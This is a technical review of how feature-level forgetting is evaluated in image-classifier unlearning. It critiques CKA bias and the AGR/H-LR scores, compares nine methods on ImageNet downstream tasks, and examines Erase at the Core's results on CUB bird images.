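For identical features, the printed equation gives 1 / HSIC(K, K)² instead of 1. That is 0.08 for the first mug example, and it would fall by a factor of 256 if all the features doubled in size. Kim and colleagues report a similarity of exactly 100 percent between the retrained model and itself, which is what the standard formula gives, so the error is probably only in the printed equation.

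### How reliable CKA is

CKA can be high for unrelated features if there are too few images. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found a score of 0.976 between two sets of random features, using 200 samples and 8,192 features. For independent noise with d features per image, the expected score is about d / (d + n), where n is the number of images, or 0.976 here. A debiased version of CKA, which corrects the HSIC terms, largely removed the effect. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also recommends debiasing and notes that the corrected score can range from −1 to 1.

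By the same formula, 2,048 noise features would score 0.15 on all 11,788 CUB images and 0.46 on the test images alone. Real features are correlated and behave like a much smaller number of independent ones, so the actual bias should be lower. Kim and colleagues mention no correction, but some of their badly damaged models score below 0.06 on CUB, so the bias in their results is probably small. It could matter for anyone who repeats the test on a few hundred images.

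Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a check that works for any similarity measure. The evaluator shuffles the rows of Y, so that each image's features in one model are paired with another image's features in the other, and recalculates the score. Repeating this many times shows what scores arise by chance. If the real score is no higher than a chosen threshold, such as the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, the calibrated score is zero. Scores above the threshold are rescaled so that the maximum is still 1. Earlier work had found that networks become more alike as they grow, but in their study most of that trend disappeared after calibration for CKA and similar measures.

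Measures based on neighbours have much less of this bias. Mutual k-NN is the share of an image's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over all images. Gröger and colleagues prove that its expected value for unrelated features is k / (n − 1) for n images, which is 0.0004 for five neighbours among all the CUB images. In the mug example, the unlearned model shares four of its five neighbours with the original model and three with the retrained model. Mutual k-NN would be a useful addition to the test because it needs no labels and extends the five-neighbour comparison to the whole dataset.

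The number of images also affects how stable the score is. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found linear CKA stable across 500 resamplings of 10,000 ImageNet images. Office-Home and CUB each exceed 10,000 images only if the evaluator uses the whole dataset instead of the test split, which is possible because CKA fits nothing and so needs no split. Debiasing can't remove all the bias, because CKA has no unbiased estimator, as *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) points out. In that paper's tests on small samples, a related measure that skips CKA's rescaling gave more accurate comparisons.

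Low scores can mislead too. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical sets of features can lower CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function while their CKA approaches zero, for instance when one contains many copies of a feature. An unlearning method could therefore reduce the similarity to the original model without removing anything. The 2024 paper on biased CKA cites earlier studies in which researchers deliberately changed CKA without changing a network's behaviour, so CKA would be a poor training target.

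### Combining the measurements into AGR and H-LR

Kim and colleagues combine k-NN accuracy and CKA in a score called AGR, for "average gap of representation-based metrics". With A as the k-NN accuracy on the downstream dataset D,

AGR = (1 − |A(h_u, D) − A(h_r, D)|) × CKA(h_u, h_r),

where h_u and h_r are the unlearned and retrained extractors and CKA uses the images in D. A perfect match on both measurements gives 1. For random forgetting, they average the gap and the CKA over Office-Home, CUB and DomainNet before multiplying. For top-N forgetting, they use only the dataset that determined which classes to remove.

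They then combine AGR with AGL, which compares accuracy on the original task, by taking the harmonic mean:

H-LR = 2 / (1/AGL + 1/AGR).

When the two scores are far apart, their harmonic mean stays close to the lower one, so good features can't make up for bad outputs, or the reverse.

Pseudo-labelling on the Office-Home top-100 forget set is a typical case. The unlearned model's k-NN accuracy is 76.2 percent and the retrained model's is 66.1 percent, a gap of 0.101. The CKA between the two models is 0.873, so AGR = (1 − 0.101) × 0.873 = 0.78. With an AGL of 0.92, H-LR is 0.84.

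Kim and colleagues also used H-LR to choose the number of training epochs for each method in the random-forgetting experiments. This probably makes those results slightly optimistic, because they tuned and evaluated each method with the same score. An owner without a retrained model couldn't tune a method this way. The top-N experiments reused the same settings, so they test more fairly how a method performs on a new request.

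### The score of a model that has unlearned nothing

A seemingly good H-LR of 0.84 means little without the original model's score for comparison. Kim and colleagues leave the original model's AGR blank, but their accuracies and CKA values are enough to calculate it. The table lists the calculated scores for the original model next to the published scores for pseudo-labelling.

| Forget set | Original's k-NN gap, in points | Original's CKA with retrained | Original's AGR (calculated) | Pseudo-labelling's AGR (published) |
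|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 100 | 3.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Office-Home top 100 | 14.2 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| CUB top 100 | 19.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| DomainNet top 100 | 3.4 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The original model scores well because both factors of AGR start high. Its k-NN gap is the removal effect, so even a large effect of 19.5 points leaves the first factor at 0.805. The second factor is high because two networks that share at least 900 training classes have a lot in common.

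AGR therefore has to be compared with this floor, which differs between forget sets. A score of 0.65 is better than the original model's score for the CUB top 100, but much worse than the original's for 100 random classes. Pseudo-labelling's 0.78 on Office-Home is only about a quarter of the way from the original's 0.71 to a perfect 1. The realistic maximum is also somewhat below 1, since even two models retrained on the same data would differ.

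The untouched model has an H-LR of only 0.09 for 100 random classes, because its AGL is only about 0.05. But an owner can fix the outputs by changing only the head, as Jeon and colleagues did with head distillation. If the head matched the retrained model's accuracies perfectly, AGL would be 1 and the extractor's AGR would still be 0.81. H-LR would then be 0.90, equal to the highest score among the nine methods on that forget set. For random classes, H-LR therefore can't distinguish the best published method from a model with unchanged features.

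The same head-only model would get 0.83 on the Office-Home top 100 and 0.72 on the CUB top 100. Pseudo-labelling got 0.84 and 0.77, so the two are slightly easier to tell apart on CUB. A simple remedy is to publish the original model's AGR alongside the others, and the H-LR of a model with the original extractor and a new head.

### What a single score hides

AGR uses the absolute difference in accuracy from the retrained model, so it does not distinguish keeping too much from losing too much. On the Office-Home top 100, the retrained model scored 66.1 percent on k-NN. SCAR scored 78.1 percent, 12.0 points higher, and contrastive unlearning scored 53.3 percent, 12.8 points lower. SCAR had kept most of the advantage that retraining removes, while contrastive unlearning had made the features considerably worse than retraining does.

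CKA happens to separate these two, at 0.69 for SCAR and 0.10 for contrastive unlearning, but it doesn't show the direction of the error either. It is clearer to report the signed difference as a share of the removal effect:

(A(h_u, D) − A(h_r, D)) / (A(h_o, D) − A(h_r, D)),

where h_o is the original extractor. This is 1 for a model that has unlearned nothing and 0 for one that matches the retrained model. SCAR gets 0.85, pseudo-labelling 0.71 and contrastive unlearning −0.90. Like the Information Difference Index, which has the same form, it becomes unstable when the removal effect is small.

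Some of the published gaps also need checking. For random labelling on the Office-Home top 100, Kim and colleagues report accuracies of 47.8 for the unlearned model and 66.1 for the retrained one, but a gap of 34.2 points instead of 18.3. The corrected gap would raise the method's AGR from 0.16 to 0.20, assuming the accuracies are right. That doesn't change the conclusion about random labelling, but it is a reason to recalculate the scores from the accuracies.

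Accuracy over a whole dataset can hide large differences in individual classes. Suppose the retrained model recognises 40 percent of mugs and 80 percent of chairs, while the unlearned model recognises 80 percent of mugs and 40 percent of chairs. If the two classes are equally large, both models average 60 percent and the gap is zero, even though the unlearned model has kept information about mugs and lost information about chairs. Averaging the absolute gap for each class would give 40 points.

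One split of CUB has too few test images for reliable results on individual classes. With 12 images of a species and an accuracy around 24 percent, the standard error is about 12 points. The evaluator could divide the dataset into five parts and use each in turn as the test set, so that every image gets tested once. That gives about 59 test images per species and a standard error of less than 6 points. The evaluator could also group the species by whether the forget set included a closely related ImageNet class, since forgetting should have the largest effect on species with such a class.

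### What the evaluation costs

These extra checks are practical because the feature measurements are fast. On the CUB top-100 forget set, Kim and colleagues measured 21 seconds for CKA and 17 for k-NN, 38 in total, compared with 1,002 for AGL. AGL takes longer because it requires running the model on ImageNet, which has about 100 times as many images as CUB. The feature measurements also needed less memory, 3.1 gigabytes compared with 5.5 for AGL.

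The timings exclude the roughly three days it takes to train the retrained model, which both AGR and AGL require. Once that model exists, repeating the k-NN test on five splits, computing a permutation baseline for CKA and scoring the original model add very little to the total time.

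## What the test found for nine unlearning methods on ImageNet

In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues applied all nine methods to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, with 100, 200 or 300 classes to forget, and tested the resulting features on Office-Home, CUB and DomainNet-126. When the forgotten classes closely resembled those of the downstream dataset, no method produced features that behaved like the retrained model's. Pseudo-labelling, DUCK, SCAR and fine-tuning kept much of what retraining removes. Gradient ascent, random labelling, SalUn and SCRUB damaged the network. Contrastive unlearning (CU) did one or the other, depending on the number of classes to forget.

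### How the settings were chosen

Kim and colleagues chose the settings behind the top-N results by tuning with H-LR on random classes, which gave them little reason to prefer a setting that removes anything from the features. On those classes, a model with its original extractor already has an AGR of 0.81, so most of the possible improvement comes from AGL, the score for outputs. A setting can therefore score best by correcting only the outputs. The top-N results may understate what the methods can do. Some might forget more if tuned on a matched forget set, and gentler settings might have avoided damaging some of the models.

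### One hundred random classes

With 100 random classes to forget, DUCK and pseudo-labelling look nearly perfect when judged by their outputs. Their AGL scores of 0.96 and 0.94 mean that the four accuracy gaps from the retrained model add up to about 4 and 6 percentage points, respectively.

Every method that keeps its accuracy on the original task also stays fairly close to the retrained model on the three new datasets, although Lee and colleagues report a larger gap of 9.5 points for CU on CUB. This closeness is weak evidence of forgetting, because the original model, which has unlearned nothing, is only 3.0 points above the retrained model on Office-Home and 2.0 on DomainNet. Pseudo-labelling's AGR of 0.84 is only 0.03 better than the original model's.

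Kim and colleagues give two AGR scores for SCAR on random classes, 0.94 in one table and 0.64 in another. The lower score is much more plausible, because AGR can't exceed a model's CKA similarity to the retrained model. A score of 0.94 would require SCAR to have a similarity of at least 0.94, far above the original model's 0.85.

### The hundred most similar classes

The differences between methods become much clearer when the forget set contains the 100 ImageNet classes most similar to the downstream dataset's. The table gives k-NN accuracy in percent for the models that kept reasonable accuracy on the original task, together with CU. Each share is the accuracy a model lost, A(h_o, D) − A(h_u, D), divided by the removal effect. The shares are calculated from the paper's accuracies and do not appear in the paper itself. For example, pseudo-labelling lost 4.1 points on Office-Home and retraining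 lost 14.2, so pseudo-labelling's share is 29 percent.

| Model | Office-Home accuracy | Office-Home share of removal effect | CUB accuracy | CUB share of removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.3 | 0% | 43.4 | 0% |
| SCAR | 78.1 | 15% | 38.5 | 25% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 76.2 | 29% | 37.3 | 31% |
| DUCK | 73.6 | 47% | 33.6 | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 73.1 | 51% | 34.5 | 46% |
| Retrained | 66.1 | 100% | 23.9 | 100% |
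| CU | 53.3 | 190% | 13.7 | 152% |

The two halves of the table come from separate experiments with different lists of forgotten classes, but their results agree well. SCAR lost the least on both datasets, pseudo-labelling came next, and DUCK and fine-tuning lost about half as much as retraining. The last two are too close to rank, since each is slightly ahead on one dataset. SCAR's loss of 2.2 points on Office-Home is not much larger than the variation of ±1.6 points between its runs on random classes, so it may have forgotten almost nothing there.

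Pseudo-labelling is the clearest example of a method that passes the output test but fails the feature test. Its AGL is 0.92 on the Office-Home list, only slightly lower than with random classes. Yet its accuracy on the Office-Home test images is 10.1 percentage points higher than the retrained model's, or about 310 more correct out of 3,100. On CUB the gap is 13.4 points. DomainNet adds little evidence because the retrained model loses only 3.4 points there.

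With random classes, fine-tuning had the lowest AGL of the methods that didn't collapse, 0.78, partly because it still classified 9.9 percent of the forget set correctly. But on the matched lists, the accuracy of its features moved about as far towards the retrained model's as DUCK's did. Someone choosing between fine-tuning and pseudo-labelling by AGL alone would have picked pseudo-labelling, though fine-tuning removed more from the features.

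Fine-tuning is expensive, however. Roughly a quarter of the cost of retraining bought roughly half of its effect.

### Features that keep too much

If an unlearned model is more accurate than the retrained model, this suggests that it has kept structure learned from the forgotten classes. The features support this for pseudo-labelling, because they are only a little closer to the retrained model's features than the original model's are. On Office-Home images, pseudo-labelling's CKA with the retrained model is 0.873, compared with 0.83 for the original model. On CUB, its published AGR of 0.65 implies a CKA of about 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the original.

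On Office-Home, SCAR's features are less similar to the retrained model's than the original model's features are, with a CKA of only 0.69. SCAR's accuracy stays near the original's, so its features have lost little of their usefulness for recognizing household objects. These results give SCAR an AGR of about 0.61, below the 0.71 of a model that has unlearned nothing.

For pseudo-labelling, the nearest-neighbour images that Kim and colleagues display resemble the original model's more than the retrained model's. These examples illustrate the accuracy figures, but they are too few to show how common the pattern is. The k-NN accuracies are stronger evidence because they cover every test image.

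DUCK and fine-tuning reached a share of about 50 percent on both datasets, whereas a model whose last layer alone had changed would have a share of zero. Kim and colleagues conclude in their abstract that current methods either ruin the features or merely modify the last layer, and the second half of that conclusion is too strong. General damage to the network could account for some of the loss, but it probably isn't the main cause, because the same settings barely lowered downstream accuracy when the forgotten classes were random.

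However, k-NN may make forgetting look more complete than it is, because it can miss distinctions that a linear probe would find. Gao and colleagues compared a linear probe with another distance-based readout, nearest class mean, after removing 20 classes from Tiny-ImageNet. These are the accuracies on the forgotten classes, in percent.

| Model | Nearest class mean | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
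| Original | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| Retrained | 44.3 | 30.4 |
| Random labelling | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| NegGrad+ | 36.8 | 54.7 |

All three unlearned models seem to have forgotten slightly more than the retrained model when tested by nearest class mean, but a linear probe shows that they keep most of the original model's ability to separate the classes. k-NN is more flexible than nearest class mean but also relies on distance, so a linear probe on Office-Home and CUB might well give DUCK and fine-tuning lower shares.

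### Damage that looks like forgetting

A downstream accuracy far below the retrained model's suggests damage to other features rather than more thorough forgetting, especially if accuracy on the retain set has collapsed as well. Random labelling scored 47.8 percent on Office-Home after the removal of its top 100 classes, which is 229 percent of the removal effect by the formula in the table. The retrained model never saw the forgotten classes and still scored 66.1 percent, so the 18.3-point gap must come from the loss of features that the remaining classes were enough to teach.

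Gradient ascent, random labelling and SalUn lost most of their retain accuracy even with random classes. SCRUB kept about 67 percent with random classes, compared with 76 percent for the retrained model. On the matched lists, SCRUB also lost its retain accuracy and scored far below the retrained model downstream. SCRUB trains on the retain set, so access to those images was not enough to prevent these losses.

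These models do have fewer usable features for the forgotten classes, but they can no longer do the job they were built for. An owner who only wanted to remove harmful content might accept that if the model had no other purpose. For everyone else the result is useless, and deleting the model would remove the forgotten classes with less effort.

An evaluator needs retain accuracy as well as similarity to the retrained model to tell a broken network from one that works but represents the forgotten class in an unusual way. Yong and colleagues compared unlearned CIFAR-10 models with retrained ones on images of the forgotten class, where a held-out retrained model had a CKA of 0.80. UNSIR scored 0.02 and Amnesiac 0.09, so both had features very unlike those of a retrained model. But UNSIR classified only 27.6 percent of retained images correctly, while Amnesiac classified 97.9 percent correctly.

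### Contrastive unlearning falls on both sides

CU is harder to classify. When forgetting 100 random classes, it did well on outputs, with an AGL of 0.92. With the top 100 classes, its downstream accuracy was 12.8 points below the retrained model's on Office-Home and 10.2 below on CUB, and its retain accuracy also dropped. With the top 200 and 300 classes, its retain accuracy recovered and its downstream accuracy rose above the retrained model's.

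The method's objective offers a possible reason for the low scores. In the form that Lee and colleagues give, the loss for a forget-set image with feature vector z_i, scaled to length 1, is

L_i = −(1/n) Σ_j (z_i · z_j) / τ = −(z_i · m) / τ,

where z_1 to z_n are the feature vectors of the retained images, also scaled to length 1, m is their mean and τ is a constant. The loss is lowest when z_i points in the same direction as m. That direction is the same for every forgotten image, so this term pulls mugs, backpacks and hammers towards a single point. A retrained model would still keep them apart, because it places each near the retained classes it resembles. If Kim and colleagues used a similar objective, CU could easily lose distinctions on Office-Home that retraining preserves.

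Ordinary training on the retain set counteracts this, and the balance between the two evidently changes with the forget set. CU scores below the retrained model in some settings and above it in others, so its accuracy would match almost exactly somewhere in between. Such a match would be weak evidence of successful unlearning, because it could result from damage offsetting leftover knowledge. On the Office-Home top 100, CU's features had a CKA of only 0.10 with the retrained model's. Measuring CKA alongside accuracy guards against misreading an equal score.

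### From 100 classes to 300

The gap for methods that keep too much grows as the forget set gets larger, while AGL hardly changes. The gap grows mainly because the retrained model loses another 10 or 11 points on Office-Home and CUB between the top 100 and the top 300, so an unlearned model has to lose more downstream accuracy to match it.

The gap between a method and the retrained model can therefore widen even if the method achieves the same share of the removal effect each time. If pseudo-labelling always achieved 29 percent of the removal effect on Office-Home, it would be 10 points above the retrained model after forgetting 100 classes and 18 points above after forgetting 300. A wider gap doesn't by itself mean that a method works less well on larger requests, so the share of the removal effect is a fairer comparison across request sizes.

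The target that AGL measures against changes little as more classes are forgotten. The retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten classes is zero whether there are 100 of them or 300, and its accuracy on the retained classes changes much less than its downstream accuracy. A method that stops predicting the forgotten classes but still classifies the others correctly will score close to 1 however many classes are forgotten. An owner who tracked only AGL would not see that the gap between the model's features and the retrained model's was growing.

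### ConvNeXt and Swin-T

Kim and colleagues extended the comparison to two newer architectures: ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, and Swin-T, a vision transformer. The clearest difference from ResNet-50 is in fine-tuning, after which Swin-T still classified 63.4 percent of the forget set correctly. That result alone limits fine-tuning's AGL on Swin-T to 0.37, compared with 0.78 on ResNet-50.

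So fine-tuning's good results on the matched lists may not carry over to other networks. Fine-tuning relies on the network forgetting the old classes once it stops training on them, and Swin-T seems to forget them slowly. This may be partly because Swin-T was first trained on ImageNet-21K, which also makes the retrained Swin-T an unreliable reference. The experiments used random classes, which are a weak test for any architecture.

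### Why the head changes first

The gradients used in training make it plausible that, as Kim and colleagues suggest, changing the head is the easiest way to meet an objective defined on outputs. For an image with features z, class probabilities p_k and target labels t_k, the classification error L changes as follows:

∂L/∂w_k = (p_k − t_k) z, and ∂L/∂z = Σ_k (p_k − t_k) w_k.

Training can lower the error by changing the head's weights w_k or the features z. All the robin photographs have similar feature vectors, so their contributions to the gradient for w_k point in much the same direction and add up. Adjusting the 2,048 weights for "robin" is enough to stop the model from labeling any of the photographs "robin". Changing the features means adjusting millions of weights in the extractor, which the retained classes also use.

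Of Kim and colleagues' explanations, only this one has experimental support. They found that most methods gave similar models whether they updated every layer or only the last. Gao and colleagues ran an independent test on smaller datasets. They removed the single CIFAR-10 class and also ten CIFAR-100 classes. Those ten make up two groups of related categories, so removing them is closer to top-N forgetting than removing ten random classes. The table gives the output accuracies in percent.

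| Method | Whole network: retained | Whole network: forgotten | Head only: retained | Head only: forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 72.2 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 2.3 |
| SalUn | 72.9 | 0.1 | 74.0 | 4.2 |
| SCRUB | 74.6 | 0.3 | 74.0 | 0.0 |
| NegGrad+ | 70.8 | 0.3 | 66.9 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 74.5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 0.0 |

Changing only the head suppressed the related classes almost completely, although NegGrad+ lost about four more points on the retained classes that way. Both experiments show that changing the head is sufficient, but not that training tends to change the head because doing so is easier. That explanation is consistent with random labelling on CIFAR-10, where the model stopped predicting a class almost at once while the accuracy of a linear probe barely changed during training.

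The explanation also covers only part of the results. DUCK and SCAR act directly on the feature vectors, so they can't meet their objectives by changing the head, yet SCAR still kept most of the downstream accuracy it should have lost. This is possibly because these methods move a forgotten image's features only as far as another class. If the features of all the backpack images move together towards the nearest retained class, they can remain a recognisable group there. Pseudo-labelling may have the same weakness, because it tends to give similar images the same new label.

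### Why some networks collapse

Kim and colleagues attribute the damage in these models to unbounded losses. Gradient ascent is the simplest example. It increases the error −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. This error is 0.01 when p is 0.99, 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 13.8 when p is one in a million. Because the error has no maximum, the method has no natural stopping point.

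Gradient ascent's updates also get stronger as forgetting proceeds. The method lowers the correct class's score at a rate proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that class. At the start, when p is 0.99, this factor is 0.01. Once the model has forgotten the image and p is 0.01, the factor is 0.99, about a hundred times as high. In ordinary training, updates shrink as the model gets an image right. Without retained images to counteract it, gradient ascent can keep distorting the network long after the model has forgotten the image.

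SCRUB fits this explanation too. It pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original's by increasing a divergence that also has no upper limit. Random labelling fits less well, because it did as badly as gradient ascent even though it minimises an ordinary classification error, which can't go below zero. CU's loss, in the form given above, is bounded as well, but CU still fell below the retrained model on the top 100 classes.

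Comparing random labelling with pseudo-labelling suggests another cause. Both train only on relabelled images from the forget set, yet with 100 random classes the network still worked after pseudo-labelling but not after random labelling. The main difference is the choice of labels. Pseudo-labelling might relabel a mug as a teapot, which already has a fairly high probability under the original model, so the weights have to change only slightly. Random labelling might label one mug a shark and the next a piano. To fit such labels, the network has to disrupt the features that mugs share, and the retained classes rely on many of the same features.

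But random labelling doesn't always ruin a network's accuracy. In experiments by Gao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a network unlearned this way kept 92.9 percent accuracy on the retained classes. A nearest-class-mean classifier using its features still identified 80.3 percent of the forgotten images, compared with 47.1 percent for the retrained model and 93.7 percent for SalUn, which almost matched the original model. Random labelling also kept almost all of its retain accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet. These experiments removed a tenth of the classes, the same proportion as the 100 out of 1,000 removed on ImageNet, so the proportion removed can't explain the collapse there. The collapse might be due to the scale of the dataset, the absence of retained images during unlearning or the chosen settings.

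The role of unbounded losses therefore remains a conjecture. A direct test would cap the loss in gradient ascent and SCRUB, leave everything else the same, and measure whether they keep their accuracy on the retain set. Running random labelling on ImageNet with and without retained images would test the other explanation.

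## A method built to erase features, tested on bird images

None of the nine methods that Kim and colleagues tested made a network's features behave like those of a model retrained without the forgotten classes. Lee and colleagues designed Erase at the Core (EC) to do this by training the feature extractor to forget at several depths. EC does well on most of their measures when the model has to forget 100 random ImageNet classes. But when it has to forget the 100 classes most like those in CUB, a dataset of bird images, its features still identify bird species about as accurately as the original model's, and twice as accurately as the retrained model's.

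### How Erase at the Core works

EC extends contrastive unlearning (CU), which pulls the feature vectors of forget-set images in among those of retained images. CU does this only at the end of the extractor, while EC does it at four points. For a ResNet-50, whose layers form four consecutive stages, the steps are:

1. Attach a small side network, or EC module, after each of the first three stages. Each module has some convolutional blocks followed by a classifier. The module after stage 1 has three blocks, the next has two and the last has one, so earlier features get more processing.
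2. Freeze the original network and train the modules' blocks for 80 epochs on the full training set, including the forget set. The objective is supervised contrastive learning, which draws together the features of images with the same label and separates the rest.
3. Unfreeze the network and compute two losses at each module and at the end of stage 4. One pulls forget-set features towards retained ones. The other is the ordinary classification error (cross-entropy) on retained images, which protects the other classes.
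4. Add up the losses, giving deeper points more weight, and update the network and the modules' classifiers. Continue for 20 epochs.

If L_CU and L_CE are the two losses at point l, the total is

L = Σ_l w_l (1.5 L_CU + 1.5 L_CE), with w = (0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0).

The deepest point gets the most weight because later layers hold more information about specific classes. All the tests use the network without its modules.

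The modules' design comes from *Contrastive Deep Supervision* (2022), in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues used side networks to train better classifiers. They argue against classification losses at early layers, because those layers normally learn simple visual patterns rather than categories, and instead use a contrastive loss on altered copies of images. EC restores the classification losses but gives them little weight at the early layers.

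Lee and colleagues also tested EC with parts removed. Without the classification losses at the modules, the Information Difference Index (IDI), which is 0 for the retrained model and 1 for the original, rose from 0.051 to 0.205. Accuracy on the retained classes also rose, from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, so the results support only the first half of their conclusion that these losses help with both forgetting and preserving the retained classes. Removing the modules gave an IDI of −0.233, meaning that the network lost more information than retraining removes.

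EC takes more computation than its 20 epochs of unlearning suggest. Training the modules takes 80 epochs on four graphics cards, while training a whole ResNet-50 takes 182 epochs. Each of the 80 epochs should take less computation than an epoch of full training because the main network doesn't change. An owner could reuse the modules for later requests, but they would still contain what they had learned from images deleted earlier.

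### Results with 100 random classes

The table compares EC with three other methods that almost entirely stopped the model from predicting the forgotten classes. COLA, from Jeon and colleagues, collapses the features of the forgotten classes with a contrastive loss and then fine-tunes the network. The accuracies are percentages, and the CKA column gives similarity to the original model on held-out images of the forgotten classes.

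| Model | Retain set | Office-Home | CUB | DomainNet | IDI | CKA with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0 | 80.3 | 43.0 | 72.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Retrained | 84.5 | 78.3 | 40.9 | 83.1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| EC | 72.6 | 76.8 | 45.0 | 80.9 | 0.051 | 0.39 |
| CU | 75.8 | 80.6 | 50.4 | 83.7 | 0.403 | 0.70 |
| DUCK | 71.2 | 78.7 | 38.0 | 81.5 | 0.538 | 0.90 |
| COLA | 72.6 | 78.9 | 38.6 | 81.0 | 0.867 | 0.89 |

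EC has by far the lowest IDI of the four, so its features contain little more information than the retrained model's about whether an image belongs to a forgotten class. In Lee and colleagues' search for images similar to a Rottweiler photograph, EC and the retrained model returned the same first image, and both returned a Labrador retriever second. DELETE, which trains the network to reproduce the original model's outputs without the forgotten classes, returned the same five images as the original in a different order.

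EC's accuracy differs from the retrained model's by 1.5 points on Office-Home, 4.0 on CUB and 2.2 on DomainNet. These small gaps are weak evidence of forgetting, because the original model, which has unlearned nothing, differs from the retrained model by 2.0 points on Office-Home and 2.1 on CUB, where it is closer than EC. On DomainNet, the original model's gap would be only 0.9 points if the earlier study's 84.0 percent replaced the doubtful 72.7.

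The Office-Home result also depends heavily on the loss weights. Lee and colleagues report seven combinations. The one they adopted has a gap of 1.5 points, while the other six have gaps of 7.6 to 16.9. The adopted combination had the highest composite score, which includes this gap, so 1.5 points is probably optimistic.

On CIFAR-100, with ten classes to forget, EC again had the lowest IDI of the ten methods compared, at 0.291. Lee and colleagues left out the transfer test there because even the original model scored about 5 percent or less on the downstream datasets.

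### Moving further than retraining does

After forgetting random classes, EC's features have a CKA similarity of 0.39 to the original model's, compared with 0.86 for the retrained model's features. Lee and colleagues count lower similarity as better, which conflicts with the privacy standard of matching the retrained model.

Lee and colleagues don't report how similar EC is to the retrained model, but the two figures set an upper limit on that similarity. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so the original and EC are 67 degrees apart, and the original and the retrained model are 30 or 31 degrees apart. EC and the retrained model must therefore be at least 36 degrees apart, so their CKA is at most about 0.80. The original's CKA with the retrained model is 0.86, so on these images unlearning with EC made the model's features less similar to the retrained model's.

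The distance from the original shows only how much a model has changed. Yong and colleagues therefore also measure the direction of the change. Let Δ_u be the difference between the unlearned and original models' mean features on a set of images, and Δ_r the same difference for a retrained model. Their measure is the cosine

Δ_u · Δ_r / (‖Δ_u‖ ‖Δ_r‖).

On a forgotten CIFAR-10 class, it was 0.93 for SCRUB and 0.96 for a separately retrained model. But SCRUB's CKA with the retrained models was only 0.52, so a model can change in roughly the right direction and still end up with differently organised features.

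Both differences in this cosine start from the original model, so it would be about 0.5 even if the two end points were unrelated vectors with similar spread. On retained images, the separately retrained model scored only 0.54, so a value near 0.5 is weak evidence about whether a method has followed retraining.

Khalil and colleagues object to contrastive unlearning more generally because pushing forgotten images out of their clusters may harm the model's performance on other images. EC was less accurate on the retained classes, classifying 73.8 percent of their held-out images correctly, compared with 76.5 percent for the original model and 77.6 percent for the retrained one.

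An owner who wants to remove harmful content might accept this loss and welcome a larger change in the features. The change helps them only if it makes the forgotten content harder to recognise, which the bird experiment tests more directly.

### Forgetting the bird classes

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment using the 100 ImageNet classes most similar to those in CUB as the forget set. The table compares CUB accuracy (in percent) after the two kinds of forgetting. The last column gives Office-Home accuracy after forgetting the bird-like classes.

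| Model | CUB, random classes forgotten | CUB, bird-like classes forgotten | Change in points | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0 | 43.0 | 0 | 80.3 |
| Retrained | 40.9 | 22.8 | −18.1 | 80.5 |
| EC | 45.0 | 45.5 | +0.5 | 79.6 |
| CU | 50.4 | 46.7 | −3.7 | 80.4 |
| DUCK | 38.0 | 29.1 | −8.9 | 78.4 |
| COLA | 38.6 | 28.9 | −9.7 | 79.9 |

Removing bird-like classes instead of random ones lowers the retrained model's accuracy on CUB by 18 points but hardly changes EC's. The measurement error on CUB is about one point, so EC's small lead over the original model matters much less than its 22.6-point lead over the retrained model.

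Office-Home works as a control because the original and retrained models score almost the same on it. A method that forgets only birds should also score about 80 percent there. DUCK and COLA come closest to forgetting only birds. Compared with the original model, each lost about 14 points on CUB, roughly 70 percent of the drop from retraining, and at most two points on Office-Home.

Some of SCRUB's apparent forgetting of birds is general damage. Its CUB score of 23.5 percent was within a point of the retrained model's and, taken alone, would make SCRUB look even better. But SCRUB also lost 8 points on Office-Home, and its retain accuracy was 62.5 percent, compared with 74.9 for the retrained model.

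Other measures suggest that EC succeeded. It never predicts a forgotten class, its IDI is 0.203, and its CKA with the original is 0.78, almost the same as the retrained model's 0.79. But two models can be equally similar to the original without being similar to each other. Because CKA is the cosine of an angle, these two values alone would allow a CKA between EC and the retrained model of anywhere from 0.23 to almost 1.

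COLA has the opposite pattern, with a poor IDI of 0.802 and a much larger loss of accuracy on CUB. The two results can differ because the IDI measures how well the features separate forgotten classes from retained ones, while CUB tests how well they separate one bird species from another. A network could become worse at separating birds from other images and still tell bird species apart.

### Two explanations for the bird score

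EC may have kept the structure that the original model learned from bird photographs. A small calculation shows how this could happen even though its loss moves the forgotten images. Suppose a bird image has features m + s·d, where m is a direction shared with retained images, d is a direction that depends mostly on the species, and s is the strength of the species information. If m and d have length 1 and are at right angles, the cosine similarity between images i and j is

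(1 + s² d_i · d_j) / (1 + s²).

Let d_i · d_j be 0.9 for two birds of the same species and 0.5 for two birds of different species. When s is 1, the similarities are 0.95 and 0.75. If unlearning pulls both images towards m and reduces s to 0.1, the similarities become 0.999 and 0.995. All the birds are now nearly alike, but the bird of the same species is still nearer. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses only the order of the distances, so its prediction stays the same and doesn't show that the differences have shrunk.

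The other explanation is that EC's extra training produced generally better features, which made up for the loss of the bird classes. If the improvement came from retained images, it would be harmless under the privacy standard. Zhang and colleagues report that contrastive training at intermediate layers improves the classification of closely related categories, and CUB consists of such categories. After forgetting random classes, EC scored between 44.3 and 49.3 percent on CUB in all seven combinations of settings, compared with 43.0 for the original model. CU, which has no modules, reached 50.4.

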